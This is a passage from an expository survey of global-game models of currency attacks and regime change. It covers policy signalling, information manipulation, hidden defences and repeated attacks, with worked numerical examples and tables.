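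The same thing happens without a market if everybody sees a noisy public report of how many people are attacking, such as news coverage of a bank run. Taken literally, people are then responding to actions others are taking at the same moment, but Angeletos and Werning get similar results when some people act early and the rest see a report of what they did. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each person instead has a private, noisy view of what others are doing, and there is one equilibrium when that view is imprecise and several when it is precise.

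Interest rates carry information, but they also change the incentives of investors and the central bank. *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski, 2005) models a currency market in which investors' trades set the domestic rate. When investors sell domestic bonds because they fear a devaluation, the rate rises, which discourages an attack by making it more expensive to bet against the currency. But a higher rate may also make the central bank less willing to keep the peg, as in Obstfeld's account, and it publicly summarizes what other investors believe. Several equilibria exist whether high interest rates or lost reserves trigger the devaluation, provided that the supply of domestic assets responds strongly enough to the interest rate and random shocks to the bond supply are small.

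The published version, *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (2006), concludes that the uniqueness results for global games do not apply to market-based models of currency crises. That claim is too strong, because a market with large supply shocks does not meet the conditions for multiple equilibria. Nikola Tarashev also gives conditions under which a similar market has a unique equilibrium. Still, the conditions for multiple equilibria describe a deep, well-informed market, which is also where the case for a threshold of 1 − p had looked strongest.

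### When a defence reveals the regime's strength

A government under threat usually acts to defend itself, and speculators can draw inferences from what it does. In *Signaling in a Global Game*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) let the government move first. It knows θ and can raise the critical probability p above its normal level, as a central bank does when it raises interest rates. Speculators see the resulting p and their own private signals, then choose whether to attack. The government bears the cost of any intervention whether or not it survives, and receives θ − A only if it survives.

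If the government had to set p before it learned θ, the threshold would be 1 − p, so a higher p would protect more regimes. But when the government already knows θ, people can also infer something about θ from its choice.

Suppose that p is normally 0.5, that errors in private signals are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and that raising p to 0.7 costs the government 0.2. In one equilibrium, people attack if their signals are below 0.5, and regimes with a strength up to 0.5 fall. People don't expect the government to raise p, and they would take a rise as a sign that it is near collapse, which would cancel the deterrent effect of the higher cost. Raising p therefore wouldn't reduce the attack, so no government does it.

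In another equilibrium, people stay out whenever they see p at 0.7. A government with θ below 0.2 values survival at less than the 0.2 it would lose by setting p at 0.7, so it does nothing and falls. If θ is between 0.2 and 0.32, the government sets p at 0.7 and avoids the attack. Above 0.32, the attack on a government that does nothing is smaller than 0.2, so the government loses less by tolerating it than by preventing it.

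People who see no intervention attack if their signals are below 0.26. Someone whose signal is exactly 0.26 knows that θ is between 0.16 and 0.36, and that a government with θ between 0.2 and 0.32 would have intervened. So θ must be either between 0.16 and 0.2, where the regime falls, or between 0.32 and 0.36, where it survives. These ranges are equally wide, so she puts the chance of collapse at one half. This equals p, which makes her indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

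| Strength θ | If people ignore interventions | If people stay out after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Falls | Falls |
| 0.2 to 0.32 | Falls | Intervenes and survives |
| 0.32 to 0.5 | Falls | Survives without intervening |
| Above 0.5 | Survives | Survives |

An intervention works in the second equilibrium because it proves to everyone at once that θ is between 0.2 and 0.32. At those strengths, attacking and holding back are both self-fulfilling, and people hold back. If they had settled on attacking instead, which was equally possible, no regime would have intervened. Regimes between 0.32 and 0.5 benefit most, since they survive without intervening.

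Angeletos and colleagues call this predicament a policy trap. The government's best policy depends on how the market will interpret it, which the government can't choose. There is a range of such equilibria, one for each level of intervention that people might find convincing, and in each one the threshold equals the cost of that intervention. In the example, the threshold can be anywhere from just above 0 to 0.5.

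This result requires both signalling and coordination. A single large speculator with very precise information would attack whenever θ was below 1, whatever the government did. The result doesn't require the intervention to affect p. A government could burn money to the same effect, because people respond to its willingness to pay. Several equilibria remain even when each person has only a private, slightly noisy signal of the policy.

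The British rate rises of 16 September 1992 fit the model only loosely, because they came after the attack had begun, whereas the government in the model acts before it.

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, asks which of these equilibria the government would prefer, comparing those in which a modest intervention convinces people with those in which they require a larger one. In the model, errors are spread evenly between −σ and σ, as in the example, and the cost of an intervention rises with the square of its size. A larger requirement always hurts the governments that intervene, because it raises their costs. If σ is at most (1 − p)/(2p), with p at its normal level, no government gains from the larger requirement. If σ is higher, some stronger governments that don't intervene gain, because they face smaller attacks.

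When p is 0.5, σ has to exceed 0.5 for anyone to gain. With σ = 1, raising the cost of a convincing intervention from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the signal below which people attack from 0.8 to 0.7. A government of strength 1.5 then faces 10 per cent of the population instead of 15 per cent. But errors this large exceed the range of strengths in which the outcome is open, so the benefit arises only when people know very little. Lukyanov also describes a vigorous defence as a "signal of fear" that can invite attack. The formal result doesn't show this, because in the equilibria it compares, nobody attacks a government that intervenes. The weaker governments lose because intervening costs them more.

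### Governments that distort what people see

People can see an interest rate rise, but not how much propaganda has reached them. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, Edmond (2011) lets a regime pay to raise every citizen's signal by a hidden amount a, so each citizen sees θ + a plus her own error. She knows that regimes do this and allows for it. The model still has only one equilibrium, with one cutoff signal and one collapse threshold. Edmond attributes the contrast with the policy-trap model, which has multiple equilibria, to what people observe. In that model they receive separate information about θ and the policy, so they can agree on different responses to the policy, whereas in Edmond's they see only the sum of θ and a, with error.

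Citizens can't fully correct for the distortion because they don't know its size. A regime that is going to fall doesn't waste money on propaganda, while one just strong enough to survive uses a lot of it. A middling signal may therefore come from a middling regime that used no propaganda or from a weaker one that inflated the signal.

Distorting signals helps a regime more when the signals are precise. In the earlier example with very precise signals, nearly everyone attacked a regime of strength 0.48 and almost nobody attacked one of 0.52. If the weaker regime could raise all signals by 0.04 and citizens did not adjust, it would escape the attack. Citizens do adjust, but too little to cancel the distortion. Edmond proves that when signals are precise enough, the regime survives whenever its strength makes survival possible, so the threshold falls towards 0 instead of settling at 1 − p.

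Edmond interprets precision as the number of media outlets and separately models their reliability, meaning how far they resist the regime's preferred message. More outlets help the regime in exactly the cases where more reliable outlets would hurt it, and a given percentage change in reliability has twice the effect of the same change in the number of outlets. Nazi Germany subsidised radios and controlled what they broadcast, and in the model both policies help the regime. Social media may increase both the number of outlets and their reliability, and if both rise by the same percentage, the regime is worse off. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since no one has measured the number or reliability of outlets for them.

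Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add an opposition leader who also knows θ and spends resources to lower citizens' signals. Some citizens always attack, and neither side knows in advance how many. In the model, a regime on the brink of collapse uses no propaganda while the opposition keeps spending, because the regime gains almost nothing from surviving but the opposition leader still gains a fixed prize if it falls. The opposition spends more when citizens' signals are more precise and less when attacking is more costly. Citizens in this model, unlike those in Edmond's, take their signals at face value, which Lukyanov and Makhmudova accept may exaggerate the power of propaganda.

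### Defences that nobody can see

A government could also strengthen its defences in secret. Jann and Schottmüller (2021), in *Regime change games with an active defender*, study a defender who invests in costly protection that potential attackers don't observe. If there are enough potential attackers, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which the defender has almost no defences and attacks almost never occur.

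An almost undefended regime can avoid a large attack because, when many people decide independently, the defender can predict the size of the attack quite accurately. If a sizeable attack were likely, and stopping it were worth the cost, the defender would prepare slightly more than enough to defeat it. The attackers would then expect to lose and would stay at home. So only very small attacks can be part of an equilibrium, and very small defences are enough to meet them. The argument needs no private signals about θ, because the defender chooses the regime's strength and there is nothing else to be uncertain about.

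However, secrecy doesn't always settle the outcome. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (2026), the defender is a large investor who wants the peg to survive. He receives his own noisy signal of θ and decides whether to spend a fixed amount of capital defending the peg. At the same time, small traders, who can't see his choice, decide whether to attack. He defends only if his signal is in a middle range, because his capital can't save a very weak peg and a strong one doesn't need it.

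If defending is expensive enough, he never does it, and the standard single threshold remains. At lower costs there can be more than one equilibrium. Lukyanov and Yosifov work through a case in which the defender's capital offsets attacks by 80 per cent of traders, defending costs him 0.71 of the value of saving the peg, and p is 0.919. They prove with computer-checked arithmetic that it has exactly three equilibria of the cutoff type:

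| Traders attack with a signal below | Strengths at which the defence is decisive | Does the defender act? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | −0.62 to 0.004 | Yes, over a wide range of signals |
| −0.56 | −0.44 to 0.044 | Yes, over a narrow range |
| −0.41 | −0.36 to 0.081 | No |

When traders are cautious, the defender's capital would decide the outcome over a wide range of strengths, so he is more likely to find it worth spending, which justifies their caution. When they are bolder, the range is narrower and he stays out, which justifies their boldness. The proof covers this case and others close to it. It shows that hidden defence can restore multiple equilibria, but gives little indication of how often it does. The contrast with Jann and Schottmüller also suggests that the form of the defence matters. Their defender can match his spending to the attack he expects, while this one can only spend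 a fixed amount or nothing.

### Noisy cues and promised news

Older models of self-fulfilling crises let expectations go either way without determining how likely each outcome is. In *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack* (2025), Mitkov calculates the probability of an attack in a game where the regime's strength is known. The only uncertainty comes from an irrelevant cue, or sunspot, which each person sees with a small private error. A defender's action also changes what attackers gain by coordinating. The probability of a coordinated attack is the same in every equilibrium in which the cue affects behaviour. The result is a probability of attack, whereas the global game gives a threshold.

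A government might instead use information to rule out the bad outcome. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a policymaker who controls what public news people receive over time. People can change their actions only at random moments, so each has to think about what those who move later will do. A put is an option that insures its owner against a fall in price, and the policymaker offers something similar against a loss of confidence. She stays silent unless too many people attack, and then she begins to release news.

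The news is lopsided, in that it will probably raise confidence in the regime a little but could lower it by more. For instance, if people think there is a 50 per cent chance that the regime is strong enough to be safe whatever they do, she might release a signal that raises this to 51 per cent about ten times in eleven and lowers it to 40 per cent otherwise. The average belief stays at 50 per cent, as it must if people interpret news correctly. She can release further signals until staying out is best whatever others do. People foresee this and expect those who move later to stay out, so they stay out themselves.

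In the model, the best outcome the policymaker could get in any equilibrium becomes the only equilibrium outcome, and with a large population she never has to release the news. The promise is also credible because even the bad signals are inconclusive, so she still has reason to continue the policy after one of them. Koh and colleagues show that the result extends to a game of regime change in which the regime's chance of failing at any moment rises with the number of people attacking it. The result assumes that she can design the news and that people will believe it, which would be hard for a government known for propaganda to achieve.

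### What holds in every equilibrium

Once the regime's own policy carries information, a forecaster can no longer name one threshold. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, show that the forecaster can still predict a good deal. They study a general version of the policy-trap game and imagine an outside observer who knows the model but not which equilibrium people are playing. They eliminate behaviour that can't be part of any equilibrium, rather than finding particular equilibria. Each round of elimination narrows what the attackers might do. This limits the policies that could make sense for the government, which in turn limits what attackers can infer from a policy.

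Weaker regimes are more likely to fall however the equilibrium is chosen, though the exact probabilities depend on that choice. In the earlier example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A regime with strength 0.1 then falls with probability 0.8, and one with strength 0.4 falls with probability 0.2.

Only governments of intermediate strength intervene, and interventions become rare as private information improves. If the errors in the example shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, governments intervene only when their strength is between 0.2 and about 0.21, rather than between 0.2 and 0.32. In the example, the option to intervene is the reason a regime with a strength of 0.4 can survive. But an observer of a well-informed market might see hardly any interventions, and could wrongly conclude that the option doesn't matter.

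Angeletos and Pavan's last prediction is that a government would want to commit to a policy before learning its strength only if it expected to be strong. Committing would guarantee a single equilibrium, but a weak government always does better by keeping the option to choose later, even though more than one outcome then remains possible.

These predictions assume that stronger governments care at least as much about survival as weaker ones, and that the extra information comes from policy rather than prices. Under these assumptions, they are much sharper than those of the common-knowledge version, which allows almost any pattern of policies and collapses at intermediate strengths. They also partly answer Weinstein and Yildiz, who argued that different small doubts select different outcomes. Angeletos and Pavan suggest treating an observer's ignorance of those doubts like ignorance of the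 equilibrium. To test the predictions, an observer would need data on strength, interventions and collapses, but not on what people believed about one another's beliefs.

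## What changes when a surviving regime can be attacked again?

The models so far allow only one attack. But if a currency peg survives, speculators can attack it again. By then they know that the first attack failed, and they may also have learned more about the central bank's position.

In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos and colleagues repeat the basic game for as long as the regime survives, with the same choices and payoffs each period. The regime's strength never changes, so any change in behaviour has to come from a change in what people believe.

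Everyone receives a new private signal in each period and averages it with the earlier ones, weighting each by its precision. The precision of this combined estimate, β, therefore grows over time. If the first three signals have precisions of 1, 1 and 98, β is 1 in period 1, 2 in period 2 and 100 in period 3. In period 2 a person's estimate is the simple average of her two signals, and in period 3 her newest signal gets 98 per cent of the weight. Angeletos and colleagues assume that β grows without limit and is always high enough to give a single threshold in a game played only once.

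People see only that the regime has survived, not what others do or how large past attacks were. Someone who attacked and lost can attack again at the same cost, and nobody runs out of money. Since no single person can affect the outcome, each can treat every period's choice as if it were the only one.

### What people learn from survival

In the first period, people play as in the one-shot game. With p = 0.5, α = 1, z = 1 and β = 1, the collapse threshold is about 0.217 (rounded to 0.22 earlier). Everyone can work this out, so if the regime survives to period 2, everyone knows that θ is above 0.217, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

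Knowing that the regime survived the first attack removes the lower dominance region. Take someone whose combined estimate in period 2 is −1. If she knew nothing about the first attack, she would put the chance that θ is 0 or less at 72 per cent, and would attack whatever others did. Because she knows the regime survived, she puts that chance at zero. The regime can't fall unless others attack it, so she will attack only if she expects them to.

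In the one-shot game, one part of the argument for a single threshold starts with people whose estimates of the regime's strength are so low that they attack whatever others do. After the first period there are no such people, so that part fails, and there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. The other part starts with people whose estimates are very high, and it holds because they still think the regime could survive an attack by everyone.

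Surviving a larger attack is better evidence of a regime's strength, so a large attack that fails discourages attacks in later periods. Within a period, by contrast, each attacker encourages others to attack. When nobody attacks, people learn nothing from the regime's survival, however many periods it lasts.

This reasoning assumes that people know which equilibrium they are in. They never see the size of an attack, so they infer what the regime survived from what everyone was supposed to do. The assumption is a strong one for a real crisis, where outsiders may not know how close an attack came to succeeding.

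### Finding the later thresholds

Angeletos and colleagues look for monotone equilibria, in which people attack when their estimates are below some cutoff. If there is an attack in period t, it has a cutoff x\*ₜ and a collapse threshold θ\*ₜ. As before, a regime exactly at the threshold faces an attack just large enough to bring it down:

θ\*ₜ = Φ(√βₜ(x\*ₜ − θ\*ₜ))

The person at the cutoff must also be indifferent, which requires her to put the chance of collapse at p. Let mₜ = (βₜx\*ₜ + αz)/(α + βₜ) be the estimate she would reach from her signals and the common prior alone. She also knows that θ is above the last threshold, θ\*ₜ₋₁, so her condition is

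1 − Φ(√(α + βₜ)(mₜ − θ\*ₜ)) / Φ(√(α + βₜ)(mₜ − θ\*ₜ₋₁)) = p

The fraction is the chance that a regime stronger than the last threshold is also stronger than the new one. If there had never been an attack, the denominator would be 1 and the condition would be the same as in the one-shot game.

In every monotone equilibrium, the first threshold is that of the one-shot game. In each later period, either nobody attacks and the threshold stays where it is, or the threshold jumps to a higher value that satisfies both conditions, if there is one. Every sequence of thresholds that follows these rules is an equilibrium.

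This procedure is simple because people's knowledge of the past reduces to one number, the highest threshold so far, however many attacks the regime has survived.

### Why there may be no new threshold, or two

In the one-shot game, the person at the cutoff becomes less confident that the regime will collapse as the threshold rises, so the probability she assigns to collapse equals p at only one threshold. After a failed attack, her confidence first rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

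An attack with a threshold of 0.217 or less is certain to fail, because every regime that weak has already fallen. An attack with a slightly higher threshold would bring down only the few regimes between 0.217 and the new threshold, so the person at the cutoff thinks success is unlikely. She becomes more confident as the threshold rises, because a wider range of surviving regimes would fall. Her confidence eventually declines, because a threshold close to 1 requires almost everyone to attack, including people with very high estimates of the regime's strength. The person at the cutoff is then one of them, and she thinks the regime is probably too strong for any attack.

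The table gives the chance of collapse as seen by the person at the cutoff, for several possible thresholds. The last column assumes no earlier attack.

| Possible new threshold | β = 2 | β = 100 | β = 100, no earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

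In period 2, when β is 2, the chance peaks at about 0.23, well below the 0.5 needed, so no second attack is possible. In period 3, when β is 100, the chance crosses 0.5 at thresholds of about 0.30 and 0.48. Three outcomes are then possible: nobody attacks; people attack if their estimates are below 0.25, bringing down regimes up to 0.30; or people attack if their estimates are below 0.47, bringing down regimes up to 0.48.

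A regime of strength 0.35 would survive the more cautious attack, joined by about 15 per cent of people, but fall to the bolder one, joined by 89 per cent. A regime of strength 0.6 would survive in every case, though about 10 per cent of people would join the bolder attack.

The equilibrium with a threshold of 0.30 is unstable. If people attacked slightly more readily than it requires, the person at the cutoff would see a better than even chance of success, and more people would join until the threshold reached 0.48. If people attacked slightly less readily, the person at the cutoff would drop out, and so would others until nobody attacked.

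*Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2004) stated that the chance of collapse always has a single peak, which would rule out more than two solutions. The published version proves this only when the last threshold is at least 0.5 and relies on simulations for lower thresholds. The main results don't depend on the single-peak claim.

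More precise signals make a second attack possible because they lead people to rely less on the information they share. With β at 100, a person whose estimate is 0.47 already believes that θ is well above 0.217, so learning that the regime survived hardly changes her beliefs. She also gives little weight to the common prior, under which the regime is probably strong.

But the regime's survival can only make her less confident than she would have been in a one-shot game with the same signals, so no new threshold can exceed the one-shot threshold. In this example, the one-shot threshold rises towards 0.5 as β grows but never exceeds it, so no sequence of attacks can bring down a regime stronger than 0.5.

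### How many attacks are possible?

Whether people ever attack again depends on the prior mean, z. With z = 1, people start with a favourable view of the regime and attack cautiously, so many fairly weak regimes survive. With z = 0 and the other parameters unchanged, the first threshold is 0.78, and better information then lowers the one-shot threshold towards 0.5. If the regime survives the first attack, everyone knows that θ is above 0.78 and that others know it too. No one then has a reason to attack again, so a regime with a poor reputation is attacked only at the start.

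The main theorem of Angeletos and colleagues divides the possible values of z with three cutoffs:

- At or below the lowest cutoff, there is one monotone equilibrium, and people attack only in the first period.
- Between the lowest and middle cutoffs, there are finitely many monotone equilibria, and in all of them attacks stop by some date.
- Above the middle cutoff, there are infinitely many equilibria, because the second attack can come at any date after a certain point.
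- Above the highest cutoff, any number of attacks can follow any date.

When p is 0.5 or less, all three cutoffs are the same and the second case disappears. Their values can be worked out from formulas in the proof. For α = 1 and a first-period β of 1, they are:

| p | Lowest cutoff for z | Middle cutoff | Highest cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
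| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

When p is 0.7, the one-shot threshold can rise above its long-run level of 0.3 before falling back to it. If z is between −0.02 and 0.08, the first threshold is above 0.3, and any later attack must come before the one-shot threshold falls back. If z is between 0.08 and 0.3, a second attack always becomes possible, but it may push the threshold above 0.3 and rule out a third.

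The top row makes the model awkward to apply to currencies. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent devaluation and a 1 per cent cost, p was 0.1. Repeated attacks are then possible only if z is above 1.43, so speculators must initially expect the peg to be strong enough to survive even if all of them attack. If speculation is this cheap and z is lower, the first attack is so large that any peg that survives it is safe from further attacks. The 1.43 threshold depends on how precise the prior and the first signals are, and it falls to about 0.9 if the first signals are very precise.

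The number of equilibria is infinite only because the game has no final date. But even a two-period game has several equilibria if z is above the middle cutoff and the second-period signals are precise enough. Multiple equilibria therefore arise with the same private signals and common prior that guarantee a single threshold in a one-shot game.

### Tranquil and distressed periods

After a failed attack, there may be a period of tranquillity in which no attack is possible. Once people have learned enough, the game enters a period of distress, in which an attack is possible but not certain.

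In the example, people can't attack again until β reaches about 48, so the regime is safe for longer when they learn more slowly. The first opportunity comes in period 49 if every signal has a precision of 1, and in period 11 if every signal after the first has a precision of 5.

The change from tranquillity to distress is abrupt. The first possible new attack has a threshold of about 0.40, rather than just above 0.217. A slight improvement in information can therefore expose every surviving regime with a strength up to about 0.40, even though the regimes themselves have not changed.

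Angeletos and colleagues prove that a tranquil phase always follows the largest attack possible in a given period. The length of this phase can vary widely. Suppose people make the bolder attack in period 3, when β is 100, and it fails. They then know that θ is above 0.48. Since no threshold can exceed 0.5, only regimes with θ between 0.48 and 0.5 are still vulnerable, and people need very precise estimates to believe that the regime is one of them. They can't attack again until β reaches about 18,000. After the more cautious attack, with a threshold of 0.30, they could attack again once β reached about 117.

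This makes precise the common view that economic fundamentals help to predict whether a currency will fall but not when. If z is above the highest cutoff, a regime with θ above 1 − p survives in every monotone equilibrium. But from some date on, people can attack it in any period, and they may attack any number of times or not at all. In the example, an observer who knew that θ was 0.6 could predict that the regime would survive, but not how often people would attack it.

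The prediction is weaker for other regimes. In the example, those with strengths up to 0.217 fall at once. Those between 0.217 and 0.5 may fall later or survive forever, depending on which equilibrium people play. This uncertain range is still narrower than in the common-knowledge game, where the outcome is open for any strength above 0 and up to 1. The model doesn't assign probabilities to the equilibria, so it gives no probability of collapse for a distressed period.

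Other theories also imply that outcomes are easier to predict than dates, so evidence of this would not be enough to confirm the model. Angeletos and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Broner in which steadily worsening conditions make devaluation inevitable, but self-fulfilling expectations keep its date uncertain. Repeated swings between tranquillity and distress while the fundamentals stay the same would be more distinctive evidence. But testing for them would require data on what speculators knew and evidence that the regime's strength had not changed.

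### Why a defence may only postpone a crisis

A central bank can prevent an attack by raising interest rates until p is above the highest chance of collapse seen by the person at the cutoff.

That peak rises as people learn. The table below gives its height if nobody has attacked since the first period. The last column assumes that a devaluation would be 10 per cent.

| β | Attack impossible if p is above | Cost of speculating needed to prevent it |
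|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| No limit | 0.78 | 7.8% |

With the original cost of 5 per cent, the bank needs no extra defence in period 2. Once β reaches 100, it has to raise the cost to 5.6 per cent, which is no longer enough when β reaches 1,000. In this example the required cost never exceeds 7.8 per cent, so a bank that could impose that cost in every period would always be safe. But high interest rates also hurt borrowers and the wider economy, and the bank may not be able to sustain them. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that the defence could eventually become too expensive to maintain, in which case the bank has only postponed the crisis.

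A successful deterrent also leaves the regime untested, so people learn nothing new about its strength from its survival, while their private information keeps improving. Once the bank lowers interest rates again, an attack may be possible immediately. A failed attack might have given the bank a long period of tranquillity, but allowing one would have been a gamble, since a regime of middling strength might have fallen.

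Sweden's defence of the krona in 1992 lasted about two months. On 16 September the central bank, the Riksbank, announced a rate of 500 per cent for commercial banks borrowing from it overnight (Library of Congress, 2022). This works out at nearly 10 per cent a week. The fixed exchange rate ended in November (Riksbank, *From crises to targeting inflation*).

The delay fits the model, but the case is weak evidence that speculators' learning brought the peg down. Sweden was in a recession and a banking crisis, so the peg itself may have become weaker. The rate rise could also have revealed something about the Riksbank's position, as in the policy-trap model. In the repeated game, people learn nothing from the defence itself.

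### Public news

In the model described so far, only private information arrives over time. Angeletos and colleagues also consider a version in which public news, such as official statistics, arrives in every period.

There are then several equilibria whatever the initial prior, even if the game lasts only two periods. Bad enough news makes a new attack possible in any period, however strong the regime has proved so far. But people can always stay out, since they know the regime won't fall without an attack.

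In the example, no attack was possible in period 2. Suppose a public report as precise as the original prior arrives in that period. An attack becomes possible if the report puts the regime's strength at about −1 or lower, which brings the shared mean down from 1 to 0. The threshold would then be about 0.75. Bad public news can therefore endanger a regime of strength 0.6, which private information alone could never bring down. A failed attack still protects the regime, but how long it does so now depends on the news. If the first attack had been larger, with a threshold of 0.4, the report would have to be even worse, at about −1.55, to make a second attack possible.

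This also limits what an outside observer can predict. An observer who knew θ but not the news could not tell whether a regime of intermediate strength would fall in a given period. Learning the news would sometimes let them rule out a collapse, but they still might not know whether there would be an attack.

### Seeing how large the last attack was

People often have some idea of how many others took part in a failed attack. They may have seen the crowd at a protest or read estimates of how much currency the central bank bought. In an extension, Angeletos and colleagues give people noisy signals of the size of the last attack. Weaker regimes face larger attacks, so these signals also carry information about θ.

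If the signals are private, their only new effect is to raise β after an attack, and people learn more from them when their earlier estimates were more precise. In Angeletos and colleagues' formulation, a signal with precision γ about an attack's size adds βγ to the precision of people's estimates of θ. If the cautious attack in period 3 fails and people receive a signal of its size with γ = 0.2, β rises from 100 to 120. Another attack is possible once β reaches about 117, so people could attack again in the next period. After the bolder attack, the same signal would make no difference, because β would have to reach about 18,000 before another attack was possible.

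A public signal can have the same effect if it suggests that the attack was large. Everyone then knows that the regime survived, but perhaps only narrowly. In either case, a failed attack can now lead directly to another, with no tranquil period between them. Angeletos and colleagues compare this to herding models of crises, in which attacks snowball because people infer from others' attacks that conditions are bad.

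Each attack can also weaken the regime for the next, which the 2007 model rules out by keeping θ fixed. Koh, Li and Uzui (2024), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, study a case in which each period's attack drains the reserves available in the next. They examine whether an attack set off by an initial shock keeps growing or dies out. Their model has no moment of collapse, so people learn nothing from survival.

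Whether the initial shock matters in the long run depends on how quickly people learn. If the precision of their estimates grows more slowly than the square of time, the shock has no long-run effect, and people end up taking the risk-dominant action. This happens if they receive one signal of the same precision each period, since precision then grows in proportion to time. If precision grows faster than the square of time, the initial shock can decide the long-run outcome. Precision could grow that fast if people repeatedly met at random and shared everything they knew.

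The square matters because each period's attack moves the next cutoff by an amount roughly proportional to the spread of people's estimates. If precision grows as the square of time, that spread shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so if learning is any slower, the cutoff can keep moving until it reaches the risk-dominant level. If learning is faster, the steps can add up to a finite distance, and the cutoff may stop short of that level. Fast learning can therefore preserve the effects of an early panic. In the 2007 model, fast learning shortens the tranquil period after a failed attack.

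## What if the regime's strength changes between attacks?

If strength is fixed, a regime that proved stronger than 0.217 in the first period is still stronger than 0.217 in the hundredth. Real regimes gain and lose reserves, allies and popular support, so surviving last year may be poor evidence of strength today. When strength can change, the repeated game sometimes still has many equilibria and sometimes has only one, depending partly on how much strength changes and partly on what people learn about it.

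### When everyone learns last period's strength

*A Theory of the Onset of Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) models the strength of a currency peg as a random walk, so each period's strength is last period's plus a random step. When people choose whether to attack, they have only private signals of the current strength. Everyone learns the actual strength at the end of the period.

People then learn nothing more from the peg's survival, because they already know exactly how strong it was. Their common prior for the next period has mean z equal to last period's strength and precision α equal to one over the variance of the step. Each period therefore repeats the one-shot game and has a single equilibrium if private signals are precise enough.

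For example, suppose p = 0.5, β = 1 and the steps have a standard deviation of 1. The collapse threshold is 0.5 if the peg's strength was 0.5 last period, 0.22 if it was 1, and 0.02 if it was 2. A peg whose strength is now 0.3 therefore falls if its strength was 0.5 last period but survives if it was 1, because people initially believe the peg is stronger in the second case. As Angeletos and colleagues point out, fundamentals in this model determine both whether a peg falls and when, unlike in the fixed-strength game.

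However, the old strength is also public information about the new one, so several equilibria can return if strength barely changes. A single threshold is guaranteed only if β is at least 0.16 with steps of 1, or at least 1,592 with steps of 0.1.

The assumption also requires a lot of information to become public. A central bank may publish its reserves after the event, but nobody publishes how much economic pain a government will bear to keep its peg, which also affects θ.

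### When people see the shock but not the underlying strength

Angeletos and colleagues extend their 2007 model by keeping θ fixed and hidden but adding a temporary shock to it each period. The regime falls if the attack is at least as large as θ plus the shock. In the currency case, θ might be the central banker's character, and the shock might reflect interest rates and other market conditions that everyone can see.

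The regime's survival still gives people as precise a lower bound on its strength as before. If the regime survived the first attack without a shock, everyone knows that θ is above 0.217. A later shock of −0.1 means that its current strength is above 0.117. The fixed-strength method still works once all the quantities move by the size of the shock.

The table shows period 3 of the earlier example, when β is 100, assuming no shocks in the first two periods and no attack in the second.

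| Shock in period 3 | Will people attack? | Highest θ at which the regime could fall |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | No | None |
| 0 | Possibly | 0.48 |
| −0.1 | Possibly | 0.58 |
| −0.3 | Certainly | 0.79 |

A small improvement in conditions rules out an attack that would otherwise have been possible, and a large enough deterioration makes an attack inevitable. When strength was fixed, an attack was never inevitable after the first period. After a shock of −0.3, people know only that the regime's current strength is above −0.083, so it might fall even if nobody attacks. People with very low estimates of its strength attack whatever others do, so the elimination argument can again start from both ends. A regime with θ = 0.6, which would have survived every attack in the fixed-strength example, now falls.

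An inevitable attack may still be tiny. In period 2, when β is only 2, a shock of −0.25 would also mean that people with low enough estimates of the regime's strength once again attack whatever others do. But practically nobody would have an estimate that low, and the attack would bring down almost no regime that could otherwise have survived.

The game with visible shocks has several equilibria whenever the fixed-strength game does, however volatile the shocks are, because shocks close to zero are always possible. Angeletos and colleagues find much the same when shocks are small and people learn each one a period late. People are then less sure whether an attack will succeed, but once they know the shock, they can again infer from the regime's survival that θ is above a definite number. In Morris and Shin's model, people learn the strength itself, so the regime's survival gives them no further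 information.

### When nobody sees the shock

If people never learn the shocks, survival no longer rules out any value of θ, because a weak regime may have been lucky. Let δ be the typical size of a shock and F(y) the chance that a shock is at most y times that size. When a share A(θ) of people attack, the regime falls with probability

F([A(θ) − θ]/δ)

People who hear that it survived multiply the prior weight on each θ by one minus this probability, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one. For normally distributed shocks and the first-period attack in the example, the chances of survival are:

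| Strength θ | No shocks | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When strength can change, someone with a low enough estimate of the regime's strength may expect bad luck to bring it down even if nobody attacks, so she will attack whatever others do. Under fixed strength, no such people remained after the first period, so their return might seem to restore a single equilibrium.

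Angeletos and colleagues prove that if hidden shocks to the regime's strength are small enough, every equilibrium of the fixed-strength game has a close counterpart in the game with shocks, except in borderline cases where the person at the cutoff would only just be willing to attack. Periods of tranquillity also remain, though a very small attack may occur in periods that had none in the fixed-strength game.

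In the 2004 version of the paper, Angeletos and colleagues show that the match holds for any chosen number of periods, but matching more periods may require smaller shocks. Over an infinite future, shocks of a given size could eventually undo the match.

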